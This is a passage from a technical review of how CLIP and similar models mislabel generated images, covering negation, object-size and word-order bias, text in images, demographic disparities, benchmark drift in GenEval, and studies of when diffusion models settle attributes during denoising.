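CLIP had little chance to learn what "not" means, because people rarely write captions about what a picture lacks. *Not Just What's There* (2026) reports that at most 0.7 per cent of training captions contain a negation. When Alhamoud and colleagues plotted the text vectors for phrases such as "a dog" and "no dog", CLIP's vectors for the two overlapped, while those from a language model trained only on text were separate.

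Larger and newer models don't solve CLIP's trouble with negation. Alhamoud and colleagues compared three sizes of OpenCLIP and found no improvement with size, and neither SigLIP nor Apple's AIMV2 beat the original CLIP. They also used Stable Diffusion to generate 10,000 pairs of pictures, with and without a certain object, and tested how often models found the right picture from its caption. Adding a negation to the captions lowered the success rate of ConCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to handle negation, by 18 points.

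Retraining on millions of captions with negations raised CLIP's accuracy on the four-way questions from 39.2 to 54.4 per cent on another set of photographs, so it still got almost half of them wrong. *Not Just What's There* leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds separate components for negation. Someone who only needs a label can avoid the problem by describing what is there, for example "a clean-shaven man". If no such phrase exists, asking a VLM a yes-or-no question is better than using a caption with "without". Cropping doesn't help, because the fault is in how CLIP encodes the caption.

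### Large objects and first words

When a picture contains several objects, the largest has the most influence on the picture's vector. Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025) measured this in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, using computer-rendered scenes of one large and three small objects. They compared each scene's vector with the vectors of single-object pictures and recorded which object was closest. They ran a similar test on captions that list four objects.

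| Model | Closest match is the large object | Closest match is the first object in the caption |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 65.2% | 50.3% |
| OpenCLIP trained on LAION | 85.5% | 64.0% |
| CLIP trained on DataComp | 85.2% | 71.1% |
| SigLIP | 77.7% | 58.1% |

Without bias, each figure would be about 25 per cent. The models that followed OpenAI's have a stronger bias, so switching to one of them could make this kind of error more common. On ordinary photographs, the same models had a weaker bias towards large objects, at 37 to 43 per cent.

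CLIP's image encoder favours large objects because it cuts the picture into patches and pools them into one vector, and a large object covers more patches. Abbasi and colleagues think this bias also leads the text encoder to favour the first object mentioned. People tend to mention the largest object first, so the text encoder learns during training to give the first object more weight. In support of this, they found that the text encoder's bias grew as one OpenCLIP model saw more training data.

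Whether CLIP picks the correct caption can depend on the order in which the caption names objects. Abbasi and colleagues replaced one object in a correct caption with an object that wasn't in the picture. OpenAI's CLIP picked the correct caption 99.6 per cent of the time when the object that differed came first, but only 52.2 per cent when it came last. SigLIP's accuracy fell from 99.5 to 72.4 per cent.

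CLIP does worst on small or secondary subjects. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) shows photographs in which CLIP barely responds to the caption "person" because a plane, bus or motorcycle dominates the scene. Crowded pictures are also difficult. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that as the number of objects in a picture grows, the picture's vector moves away from the vector for any one object's name. Beyond six to eight objects, it is no closer to the vectors for those names than the vector of random noise.

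In an audit of generated pictures, this affects prompts such as "a bus driver at work", where the driver may fill only a small part of the frame. Cropping to the person, as Lyu and colleagues' method does, solves most of the problem. To label the background in a picture of a car, the researcher would have to cover the car instead, because a car that fills most of the frame leaves few patches for the street or field behind it.

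Abbasi and colleagues found a related effect in Stable Diffusion, where the order of the objects in the prompt influences how prominent they are in the picture. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts, so the generator and the labeller can be biased toward the same object. A generator may draw the second object in a prompt small, and CLIP is then likely to miss it, so the labels would understate how often the generator draws that object.

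### Writing and texture

CLIP can also mislabel an image because of text in it. In 2021 OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple. CLIP had labelled the bare apple "Granny Smith", but with the note it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7 per cent. Many pictures on the web, such as those of posters, book covers and packaging, contain words that also appear in their captions, so recognising those words helps CLIP match images to captions in training.

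Words written in a picture can change the label CLIP gives it. The problem was limited with older generators, whose lettering was mostly illegible, but current ones can write readable shop signs and slogans. A white van with "Red Line Couriers" on its side could get the label "red", and a men's barber sign could affect the label of a woman standing in front of it. Masking the background removes the barber's sign but not the lettering on the van. One precaution is to run a text detector over the pictures and check by hand the labels of any that contain a word from the captions.

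Surface texture misleads CLIP as well. Clark and Jaini tested it on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. CLIP identified the shape in 51.6 per cent, compared with 72.5 per cent for Stable Diffusion and 84.4 per cent for Imagen, both used as classifiers. Photographs rarely show such combinations, but users of image generators often ask for them, such as a cat made of wood or a car covered in moss.

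### Errors that differ between groups of people

When CLIP labels people's gender, it often makes more mistakes for some groups than for others, as Lyu and colleagues' figures for men and women showed. Cropping the images to the person narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women only slightly, from 7.3 to 6.6 points.

The list of captions can create gaps in error rates between groups of people. In the paper that introduced CLIP, Radford and colleagues had the model label FairFace portraits using captions for combinations of race and gender, plus captions for animals, such as "gorilla", and criminals, such as "thief". CLIP gave an animal label to 4.9 per cent of all the portraits, but to about 14 per cent of those of Black people and below 8 per cent of those of every other racial group. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women.

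Children were the most likely to be given an animal or crime-related label, apparently because no caption suited them. When Radford and colleagues added the caption "child", the share of three- to nine-year-olds given such a label fell from 35.0 to 4.3 per cent, with the same model and pictures. CLIP has to choose a caption from the list even when none is suitable, so most of the errors affect people the list leaves out.

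CLIP also applies neutral captions unevenly across groups. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) gave CLIP the caption "a photo of a person" alongside captions that named a race or ethnicity. CLIP chose the neutral caption for 47.9 per cent of White people, but for at most 5.0 per cent of people in each of the Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian, and Latino or Hispanic groups. This is probably because caption writers tend to mention race when a person isn't White and omit it otherwise, so CLIP learns to associate "person" with White people. CLIP also ranked "person" above the gender captions for 26.7 per cent of men and 15.2 per cent of women.

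If an audit adds the caption "a person" for unclear pictures, CLIP would also assign it to clear pictures of White people and of men, and discarding those pictures would undercount both groups. Putting a word for race in every caption, including "White", avoids that imbalance, though Bansal and colleagues still found CLIP's skin colour labels too unreliable to use.

The tests of newer models barely address any of this, since they mostly cover objects, colours, counts and negations. Sbrolli and colleagues deliberately left people out of their list of objects. A better score for SigLIP on coloured cubes is therefore no evidence that it labels men and women equally well.

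### Why these errors don't average out

Errors caused by prompt phrasing are the closest to random noise, and averaging over templates reduces them. The other errors are systematic. Colour errors usually assign an object the colour of a neighbouring one, size errors favour whatever fills the frame, and missing captions cause a whole group of people to be mislabelled. A larger sample will contain these errors in the same proportions.

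Comparing two sets of pictures cancels CLIP's errors only if both sets contain the same mix of scenes. Suppose two generators draw every car red, but the first puts a green object next to the car in 10 per cent of its pictures and the second in 40 per cent. If CLIP gives the car the other object's colour 51.7 per cent of the time, as in the test with unnatural colours, it will label about 5 per cent of the first generator's cars green and 21 per cent of the second's. The difference of about 16 points comes entirely from how often a green object stands next to the car, because CLIP's error rate on each kind of picture is the same for both generators.

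The same example shows why correcting the totals can fail. A confusion matrix measured on pictures of single cars would contain almost none of these errors, and one measured on the first generator would be wrong for the second. The remedy is to sort the pictures by whatever causes the errors and measure CLIP's error rates for each group. An object detector can separate pictures with one object from pictures with several. For a single large object with plain, distinct captions, the error rates may be low enough to use the labels without correction. For crowded scenes, cropping first or using another labeller is usually better.

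## Whether an error rate measured once holds for newer generators

CLIP's accuracy depends on what a picture shows, so an error rate measured on one generator's pictures holds for the next generator only if both produce similar pictures. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) use the term benchmark drift for a fixed automatic judge increasingly disagreeing with people as generators change. They looked for it in GenEval, whose colour check relies on CLIP.

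### GenEval two years later

Eight generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 (2022) to Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (2025), each produced one picture for each of GenEval's 553 prompts. Six of them also produced pictures from longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, which many recent generators use by default. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt, for a total of 23,226 annotations, and the majority decided. All three agreed on 85.1 per cent of the pictures.

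The table shows the share of pictures that passed. A positive gap means that people passed more pictures than GenEval did. (Two gaps differ by 0.1 from the scores beside them because of rounding.)

| Generator | GenEval | People | Gap | Gap with longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | −2.4 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 3.1 | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | 5.4 | 6.7 |
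| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 10.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.1 | 15.7 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 11.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 17.7 | 14.6 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of people's for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini. Papers that use GenEval often report gains of only 2 or 3 points over the previous best model. People also ranked Gemini first, while GenEval's scores put it third. The 2023 validation gave no reason to expect this, because GenEval's scores were too low but in the right order.

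### How much of the gap comes from changed error rates

A growing gap doesn't prove that GenEval's error rates changed, because its score also depends on how many pictures are correct, just as CLIP's share of "man" labels depended on how many men there were. Let $f$ be the fraction of correct pictures that GenEval fails, and $g$ the fraction of wrong pictures that it passes. If nearly all pictures are correct, GenEval can fail many correct pictures but pass only a few wrong ones, so its score ends up below the true share of correct pictures even when $f$ and $g$ stay the same.

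The scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL fit an $f$ of about 20 per cent and a $g$ of about 19 per cent. With those rates, GenEval would agree with people on about 81 per cent of pictures, close to the 83 per cent that Ghosh and colleagues measured in 2023. The same rates would produce a gap of 17 points for Gemini, almost exactly what the audit found, and gaps of 15 and 17 points for Bagel and Qwen-Image, larger than the measured gaps. The estimate is rough, since it rests on two generators with 553 pictures each, but better generators alone could explain most of the growth in the gap. The 2023 study also suggests this, since GenEval was already 11 points too low for IF-XL, the best generator in that study.

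The audit gives better evidence that error rates differ between generators. With the longer prompts, people passed 94.8 per cent of Qwen-Image's pictures and GenEval passed 87.2 per cent. GenEval must therefore have failed at least 8 per cent of the correct pictures, and at most 13.5 per cent if it passed every wrong one. For FLUX.1-dev, the same calculation gives between 16 and 21 per cent. The ranges don't overlap, so a rate measured on one of these generators would be wrong for the other. Qwen-Image is newer and has the lower rate, so a generator's age is a poor guide to how well old error rates fit it.

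### Which part of GenEval fails

These figures cover GenEval's object detector, mask and CLIP together. Kamath and colleagues don't break the gap down by category, and both of their examples of failure come from the detector, not CLIP. The detector learned to recognise objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which dining tables usually appear from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It found no dining table in a picture from Bagel that shows one. In another Bagel picture, it labelled a toothbrush hovering above a bus, as the prompt asked, as a bird.

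*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) describes a system that checks a generated picture against the prompt, then edits it or draws a new one if something is missing. GenEval failed 227 of the final pictures, and the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge them again.

| Category | Failed by GenEval | Judged correct by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One object, one colour | 41 | 29 (71%) |
| Two objects, two colours | 90 | 75 (83%) |
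| Counting | 41 | 35 (85%) |
| Position | 36 | 32 (89%) |
| Two objects | 16 | 16 (100%) |
| One object | 3 | 3 (100%) |
| All | 227 | 190 (84%) |

GPT-5.5 agreed with GenEval's failures most often in the category with one coloured object. If GPT-5.5 was right, GenEval wrongly failed at least 8 per cent of the correct pictures in that category and at least 19 per cent of the correct pictures with two coloured objects. These are minimums because nobody rechecked the pictures that GenEval passed.

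Mun and colleagues show some of the disputed pictures with GenEval's reasons. In the two examples with one coloured object, the detector missed the object, a black teddy bear in one and a blue carrot in the other. In the examples with two objects, it missed a yellow stop sign, and the other three mistakes are wrong colours: a green tennis racket labelled brown, a red apple labelled pink and a white baseball glove labelled brown. The racket may be a masking problem, because the background shows through the strings. The apple and the glove look more like errors by CLIP. So CLIP's colour labels cause some of the failures, but we can't tell how many from a few chosen examples.

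*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) scored Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with both GenEval and a newer VLM judge, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. GenEval passed 68.3 per cent of the prompts and the VLM 75.8 per cent. After part of the generator was retrained, the figures were 77.6 and 83.5 per cent. The VLM's pass rates were 6 to 8 points higher than GenEval's, but the improvements were similar, at 9.2 points on GenEval and 7.7 on the VLM. GenEval may therefore still be useful for comparing two versions of one generator, whose pictures probably look alike. The comparison included no human judgements, and the evidence for the VLM's accuracy is its agreement with larger models, including 90 per cent agreement with GPT-6 Sol on individual requirements.

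### Replacing one verdict with many small questions

GenEval 2 has 800 new prompts and a new scoring method, Soft-TIFA, which breaks each prompt into its separate requirements and uses a VLM to answer one question about each. The prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" has seven questions, such as "How many bicycles are in the image?" and "What color are the bicycles?" Each question's score is the probability that the VLM gives to the right answer.

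In the worked example from Kamath and colleagues, FLUX.1-dev got both counts wrong. The two counting questions score almost zero, and the other five score 0.99 each. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, which estimates the share of requirements that the picture meets. The geometric mean, the seventh root of the product, estimates whether the picture meets all of them. It is 0.01 because a single near-zero score makes the product small.

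Kamath and colleagues expect Soft-TIFA to drift less than VQAScore, which asks a VLM whether the picture shows the whole prompt. They suggest that a change in the look of pictures has less effect on a VLM's answer to a simple question. They ran both methods with three versions of the Qwen VLM, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, on pictures from all eight generators. They measured how often a correct picture scored higher than an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With VQAScore, each VLM did well on generators older than itself and worse on newer ones. Soft-TIFA's scores declined less on the newer generators.

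| VLM that answers the questions | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (August 2024) | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) | 88.1% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 90.6% |

Soft-TIFA was better with every Qwen model and slightly worse with GPT-4o. Kamath and colleagues warn that a larger change in pictures could cause the same drift in Soft-TIFA. Its scores also don't match people's in absolute terms. People judged 31.0 per cent of Gemini's pictures entirely correct, while Soft-TIFA gave 44.6 per cent. For verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA scored far too low, at 31 per cent against people's 65.

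Soft-TIFA's question about the bicycles' colour is very close to attribute labelling, and the audit suggests that such questions remain more reliable on newer generators than a single verdict does. But the audit doesn't report how accurate the colour answers were for each generator, which someone counting red cars would need to know. The closest evidence is the small DefaultShift audit, in which a VLM's colour accuracy differed by up to 4 points between a generator and its faster versions.

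### Faces, where the rates did carry over

Teo and colleagues tested whether a classifier's accuracy on real photographs predicts its accuracy on generated images. They trained four image classifiers on celebrity portraits from CelebA-HQ to recognise gender and black hair. They measured the classifiers' accuracy on other portraits from the same collection, then on hand-labelled faces from two generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. In the 32 resulting pairs of accuracy rates, the two rates never differed by more than 1.7 percentage points.

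The small differences barely affected the corrected totals. Uncorrected estimates of the share of women among StyleGAN2's faces were off by 8.7 per cent of the true value on average. Correcting them with the error rates from real portraits reduced this to 0.90 per cent, and using the rates from the generated faces reduced it to 0.68 per cent.

This was an easy test, because both generators had been trained on faces from CelebA-HQ. CLIP's rates also carried over to Stable Diffusion, which had not. Across five prompts, CLIP correctly labelled 99 to 100 per cent of the women and 97 to 98 per cent of the men, similar to its results on the real portraits. But the prompts asked for a photo of a face, so the pictures again resembled the portraits. Teo and colleagues warn that the correction could perform poorly if the real photographs differ much from the generated pictures.

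### 99.8 per cent and 90.15 per cent

CLIP classified women correctly far less often on the pictures that Lyu and colleagues labelled than on the celebrity portraits, and several things could have caused the difference.

| | Teo and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP version | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 (larger) |
| Pictures | Real celebrity portraits | Generated people in many jobs, activities and places |
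| Generators | None | Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
| Women labelled correctly | 99.8% | 90.15% |
| Men labelled correctly | 97.5% | 97.45% |

The captions probably aren't the cause, because Lyu and colleagues' improved detector used the same wording as Teo and colleagues and still mislabelled 7.6 per cent of women. The version of CLIP is also an unlikely cause, since the larger model did worse. The generated pictures can't be the whole explanation either, because CLIP labelled Stable Diffusion's faces almost perfectly.

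The remaining factor is the content of Lyu and colleagues' pictures, which often include clothes, tools and a workplace. Cropping to the person removes only some of that, so stereotypes about jobs could affect CLIP's labels. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female ones for the caption "doctor" and 0.061 lower for "nurse". CLIP might therefore lean towards "male" for a woman in a doctor's coat, but the experiment used captions about jobs and didn't test gender labels.

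In the earlier example, correcting Lyu and colleagues' labels with the CelebA-HQ rates made the result worse. Whether borrowed rates help or harm depends on the share of women. The table assumes that Lyu and colleagues' rates are correct. At 20 per cent women, CLIP labels 0.20 × 0.9015 + 0.80 × 0.0255 = 20.07 per cent "female", which is almost exactly right because its two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But correcting with the borrowed rates lowers this to 18.1 per cent.

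| True share of women | CLIP's labels | "Corrected" with CelebA-HQ rates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 81.4% | 81.1% |

CLIP's accuracy on men was nearly the same in both studies, so correcting with the CelebA-HQ error rates removes the error from men labelled as women. It does almost nothing about women labelled as men, because there were hardly any on CelebA-HQ. The correction therefore helps only when fewer than about 12 per cent of the people are women. Above that, it makes the estimate worse, because the two errors had been partly cancelling out and it removes only one of them.

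Hand-labelling 50 images of women would have caught the problem. CLIP would mislabel two or more of them 96 per cent of the time if its true accuracy were 90.15 per cent, but less than 1 per cent of the time if it were 99.8 per cent. Detecting a smaller fall, such as from 95 to 90 per cent, with reasonable confidence takes nearly 200 images.

Validating CLIP once can overstate its accuracy. *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023) found very high precision and recall for CLIP's gender labels on generated pictures, and concluded that CLIP could remove the need for human annotation. But its prompts named the gender, as in "a Middle Eastern female construction worker", which may make gender easier to recognise than in an ordinary audit. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier reports of up to 98 per cent agreement between CLIP and people. On their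 own 6,000 pictures, CLIP's label matched the human one only about 84 per cent of the time, including pictures where people couldn't determine the gender.

### Generators that contain CLIP

Some generators contain part of the model that labels their pictures. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) uses CLIP to label gender in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and notes that Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP. Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev process prompts partly with CLIP too. The generator and the labeller may therefore make the same mistake, which would then go unnoticed. For example, if CLIP's text encoder associates "nurse" with women, the generator may draw mostly women, and CLIP may then rate those pictures as the best match for "nurse".

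*Bias Begets Bias* calculates that a generator that draws only male doctors and only female nurses gets a CLIP score over 5 per cent higher than one that draws a balance of men and women in both jobs. This shows that CLIP gives stereotyped pictures higher scores, but not that its labels are less accurate when the generator shares its text encoder.

*Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) compared CLIP with DeepFace, a separate face classifier, on 140 people cropped from generated pictures of doctors. CLIP labelled 12 of the 13 people that DeepFace labelled as women as women too, plus about 21 of the 127 that DeepFace labelled as men. If CLIP tended to miss female doctors, it should have found fewer women than DeepFace, not more. The paper concludes that CLIP is largely unbiased and that the bias comes from the generator. The evidence for this is weak, because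 DeepFace also makes mistakes and 13 women is a very small sample.

Sharing a text encoder also doesn't guarantee shared mistakes. In Clark and Jaini's test, Stable Diffusion 1.4 matched colours to shapes far better than a CLIP model did, although it encodes prompts with CLIP. The GenEval audit is inconclusive. If CLIP overlooked the mistakes of generators that contain it, GenEval should score those generators more generously. With ordinary prompts, GenEval underrated Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, which contain CLIP, by less than the newest generators, but with longer prompts its largest gap was for FLUX.1-dev, which also contains CLIP. A direct test would switch off the CLIP encoder in a generator with several text encoders and check whether CLIP's error rates on hand-labelled pictures change.

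Newer generators are moving away from CLIP for encoding prompts. Abdulrahman and colleagues report that FLUX.2-klein encodes prompts with a language model, Qwen3-8B, and Qwen-Image-2.1 with a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Kamath and colleagues use Qwen3-VL-8B to answer Soft-TIFA's questions, so replacing CLIP with that judge would remove the overlap between generator and judge for Stable Diffusion but create one for Qwen-Image-2.1.

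## Attribute-agreement curves drawn from CLIP labels

Each point on an agreement curve comes from a new batch of regenerated pictures, so a curve drawn from CLIP labels relies on CLIP's error rates staying the same across noise levels. Li and Chen drew conclusions from such curves in two Stable Diffusion 2.1 experiments, one on cars and one on portraits.

### Cars on an empty street

Li and Chen generated 250 pictures from a single prompt for a wide, realistic photo of a car in the middle of an empty street, with a "brightly colored car, black and white background". The generator took 500 denoising steps. They ran the noise-and-regenerate test for steps between 350 and 490, with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the labeller.

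| Attribute | Candidate captions | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Background | "car in a city", "car on a road", "car in a field" | 25 points between steps 480 and 490 |
| Size | "big car", "medium car", "small car" | 15 points between steps 470 and 490 |
| Colour intensity | "black or white car", "pale colored car", "brightly colored car" | More gradual, between steps 450 and 470 |

Denoising counts down from step 500, so higher step numbers come earlier. Noise up to step 490 changes the background label much more often than noise up to step 480, which suggests that the background settles between those two steps, within the first 20 steps of denoising. By the same reasoning, the colour settles 30 to 50 steps in. Li and Chen concluded that the generator settles a car's size and background before its colour.

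In their account of the experiment, Li and Chen mention no check of the labels against human judgement and no error bars. The two larger falls are too big to be due to chance. With 250 pictures, the difference between two points on a curve has a standard error of at most about 4.5 points, so a fall of 15 points is more than three standard errors.

The gradual fall in the colour curve is harder to interpret, because the prompt already asks for a brightly coloured car. If 80 per cent of the pictures from this prompt got the label "brightly colored car" and the rest divided evenly between the other two labels, two unrelated pictures would agree 66 per cent of the time. The curve could then fall by only about a third, however much noise Li and Chen added. Their curves also stop at step 490, so they don't show the level each attribute would reach at full noise.

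### Laboratory technicians

In their second experiment, Li and Chen generated 200 pictures from the prompt "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician", this time with 100 denoising steps. They used CLIP to match each picture to either the ", male" or the ", female" version of the prompt. Agreement fell from over 80 per cent to roughly 50 per cent between steps 80 and 84, and Li and Chen call this range a critical window for gender. They again mention no label check or error bars, though a 30-point fall among 200 pictures is about six standard errors.

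With two possible labels, two unrelated pictures from the same prompt get the same label at least half the time, and exactly half only if the labels are equally common. So the fall to 50 per cent suggests that noise up to step 84 erases nearly all trace of the original person's apparent gender, and that CLIP labels about as many regenerated technicians "male" as "female".

Steps 80 to 84 of 100 correspond to steps 400 to 420 of 500, which is later in denoising than any of the changes in the car pictures. Gender settled after 16 to 20 per cent of the denoising, and the car's colour after 6 to 10 per cent. Each figure comes from one prompt, so the comparison doesn't show that gender generally settles later than colour.

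### Restarting from a saved step

Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) had already used CLIP to track attributes in this way in *The Journey, Not the Destination*. They wanted to trace the features of a generated picture back to the training pictures responsible, so they needed to know at which steps each feature appears. They used Stable Diffusion 2 as the generator, although Li and Chen describe it as version 2.1.

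They generated one picture, of a woman sitting on a chair beside a vase, in 300 steps. They then took the unfinished picture at a given step and finished denoising it 60 times with fresh noise. For a pair of phrases such as "white blouse" and "dark blouse", they used CLIP to measure which was closer to each finished picture, and they plotted the average likelihood at each step. Most features appeared within a short range of steps, but that range differed between features.

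This curve describes a single picture, while Li and Chen's curves average over hundreds. An average can fall gradually even if every picture settles abruptly, because the pictures may settle at different steps. The gradual colour curve for the cars therefore doesn't show that colour settles gradually in any one car. A steep average is stronger evidence about individual pictures, since many of them must change at about the same step to produce it.

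Georgiev and colleagues also come closest to testing CLIP as the labeller for such curves. With a small generator trained on CIFAR-10, they restarted the generation of a horse picture from many steps and used a trained classifier to count how often the result was still a horse. The share rose rapidly between steps 650 and 500 of 1,000. For further pictures, they compared two trained classifiers with zero-shot labels from CLIP-H/14, a much larger model than the one Li and Chen used. With all three, the likelihood of getting the same kind of object rose sharply over a short range of steps. This is reassuring for objects as different as horses and trucks, but it doesn't test whether CLIP can detect a change from "pale colored" to "brightly colored".

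Li and Chen expect their windows to lie at lower noise levels than those found by restarting, because adding noise to a finished picture can itself change its features. But Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, uses the fact that a perfect model that adds fresh random noise at each denoising step runs the noising process backwards. A finished picture and its noisy version are then related in the same way whichever came first, so for such a model the two tests should give the same curve on average.

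The equivalence fails when denoising adds no fresh noise. In a toy problem with three classes, Khilar measured the noise level at which the classes separate, both along denoising runs and in data with added noise. The ratio of the two levels was 1.00 when denoising added fresh noise and 1.36 when it didn't. Li and Chen used denoising with fresh noise, so a gap between their test and a restart would mainly reflect imperfections in Stable Diffusion.

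### Why widely separated groups settle first

Li and Chen ran the car experiment to support a theory, which treats a generator's possible pictures as a mixture of groups. In the simplest case, there are two groups with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the points in each are scattered around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Adding noise for a time $t$ shrinks every point towards zero by a factor $e^{-t}$ and adds enough randomness to keep the scatter at 1. (Here $t$ is a continuous measure of noise, not a step number.) The distance between the centres is then

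$$2\|\mu\|e^{-t}$$

When this distance is much larger than 2, you can still tell which group a noisy point came from. When it is much smaller, the groups overlap almost completely. The change happens around $t = \ln\|\mu\|$. During denoising, a point can end up in either group until the noise falls to about that level, and then it stays in one of them. Groups that are further apart have a larger $\ln\|\mu\|$, so they separate earlier in denoising, at a higher noise level.

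Li and Chen illustrate this with four groups on a line, centred at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. The two groups on each side are 200 apart, so they merge at about $t = \ln 100$, or 4.6. The left and right pairs are nearly 30,000 apart and merge at about 9.6. With a little noise, a point returns to its own group. With noise between the two levels, it can return to either group on its side, and with more noise it can return to any of the four. An agreement curve for "left or right" would therefore stay high long after the curve for "which neighbour" had fallen.

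Li, Karan and Chen (2025) prove a more general version in *Blink of an eye* that makes no assumption about the shape of the groups. They consider a larger group, such as all cars on a road, and a smaller group within it, such as the bright ones. The proof requires noise that meets two conditions, both stated using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

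1. The noisy small group is almost indistinguishable from the noisy large group, with a distance of at most $\epsilon$.
2. The noisy large group is still almost completely separate from everything else, with a distance of at least $1-\epsilon^2$.

If both conditions hold, regenerating a picture from the small group gives nearly the same distribution as drawing one at random from the large group. The distance between the two distributions is at most $\epsilon(1+\max(1,W)/\sqrt{2})$, where $W$ is the ratio of the total weight of pictures outside the large group to the total weight of those inside. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the bound is 0.085 when the two weights are equal and 0.37 when the outside weight is nine times the inside weight, so the guarantee is much weaker for rare groups.

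The theory predicts the order in which the curves for the cars fall only if we know how far apart the groups are in Stable Diffusion's compressed space, and Li and Chen don't report those distances. They used the theory to interpret the order they observed, so the experiment fits the theory but doesn't test a prediction made in advance. They also point out that their theorems need well-separated groups, whereas colour and height vary continuously. For example, an orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than it turns purple. Two of their three attributes, size and colour intensity, are continuous.

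Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, tested the idea more directly. Their formula predicts the time from the training data alone:

$$t_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\Lambda$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the variance of the data along the direction where they vary most. For the two groups above, that direction runs between the centres and the variance is $\|\mu\|^2+1$, so the formula gives almost exactly $\ln\|\mu\|$ when the groups are far apart.

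They trained small generators on five sets of images, each with two classes, such as pandas and seashores. They stopped the denoising at time $t$, finished the picture twice with independent noise, and had a trained classifier decide whether both results showed the same class. The classifier was more than 95 per cent accurate on test images. The share of matching pairs, plotted with error bars of three standard errors, rose from half at high noise to all of them at low noise. The predicted times ranged from 0.56 to 2.05, but the five curves looked much alike after each was rescaled by its own predicted time. This is much better evidence than the car experiment, though it comes from simpler generators and classes that are easy to tell apart.

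More recent work has extended the theory to other kinds of generator. *Blink of an eye* also applies to language models, and *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same phases for data made of separate symbols. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that the time at which the groups separate depends on how strongly two kinds of data are linked.

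### Curves that don't use candidate captions

Khilar made the most careful measurement of when a generator settles on a class. Khilar took 320 pictures from a CIFAR-10 generator, paused each at 12 noise levels and finished it 12 times from every level, for a total of 46,080 restarts. A classifier with 98.4 per cent test accuracy labelled the results. Khilar counted a picture as settled at a noise level if, at that level and every lower one, no more than one of the 12 restarts ended in a class other than the picture's own.

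The choice between vehicle and animal settled at about twice the noise level at which the specific class settled. The ratio varied from 1.75 to 2.5 depending on how strictly Khilar defined "settled". A method that needs less computation, which looks for the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into two clusters, ranked the class pairs similarly (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.88). But the noise levels it estimated were arbitrary, because putting the same scores on a different scale changed them by a median factor of 4.5.

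Conclusions about order are therefore safer than conclusions about exact steps. But Khilar's order is safer than Li and Chen's, because one accurate classifier judged all the classes. Li and Chen compared three attributes using a separate list of captions for each, and CLIP may make more mistakes with one list than with another.

Sclocchi and colleagues had earlier compared activations inside an image classifier. In *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) used CLIP without its text encoder. They compared CLIP's vectors for small patches of each picture before and after regeneration, and measured how strongly changes in one patch correlated with changes in others. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports this measurement for 344 starting pictures with 128 regenerations each. The correlation was strongest at 60 to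 70 per cent of the noise schedule, which the 2025 work identifies with the point where the class changes.

This method never compares a picture with a caption, so it doesn't depend on caption wording and can't attach a neighbouring object's colour to the car. However, it doesn't show which attribute changed. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead trains classifiers for gender, age and race on the generator's internal activations. Their accuracy rises as denoising approaches the finished picture, so they could track an attribute without labelling the finished picture, but they need labelled training examples for each attribute.

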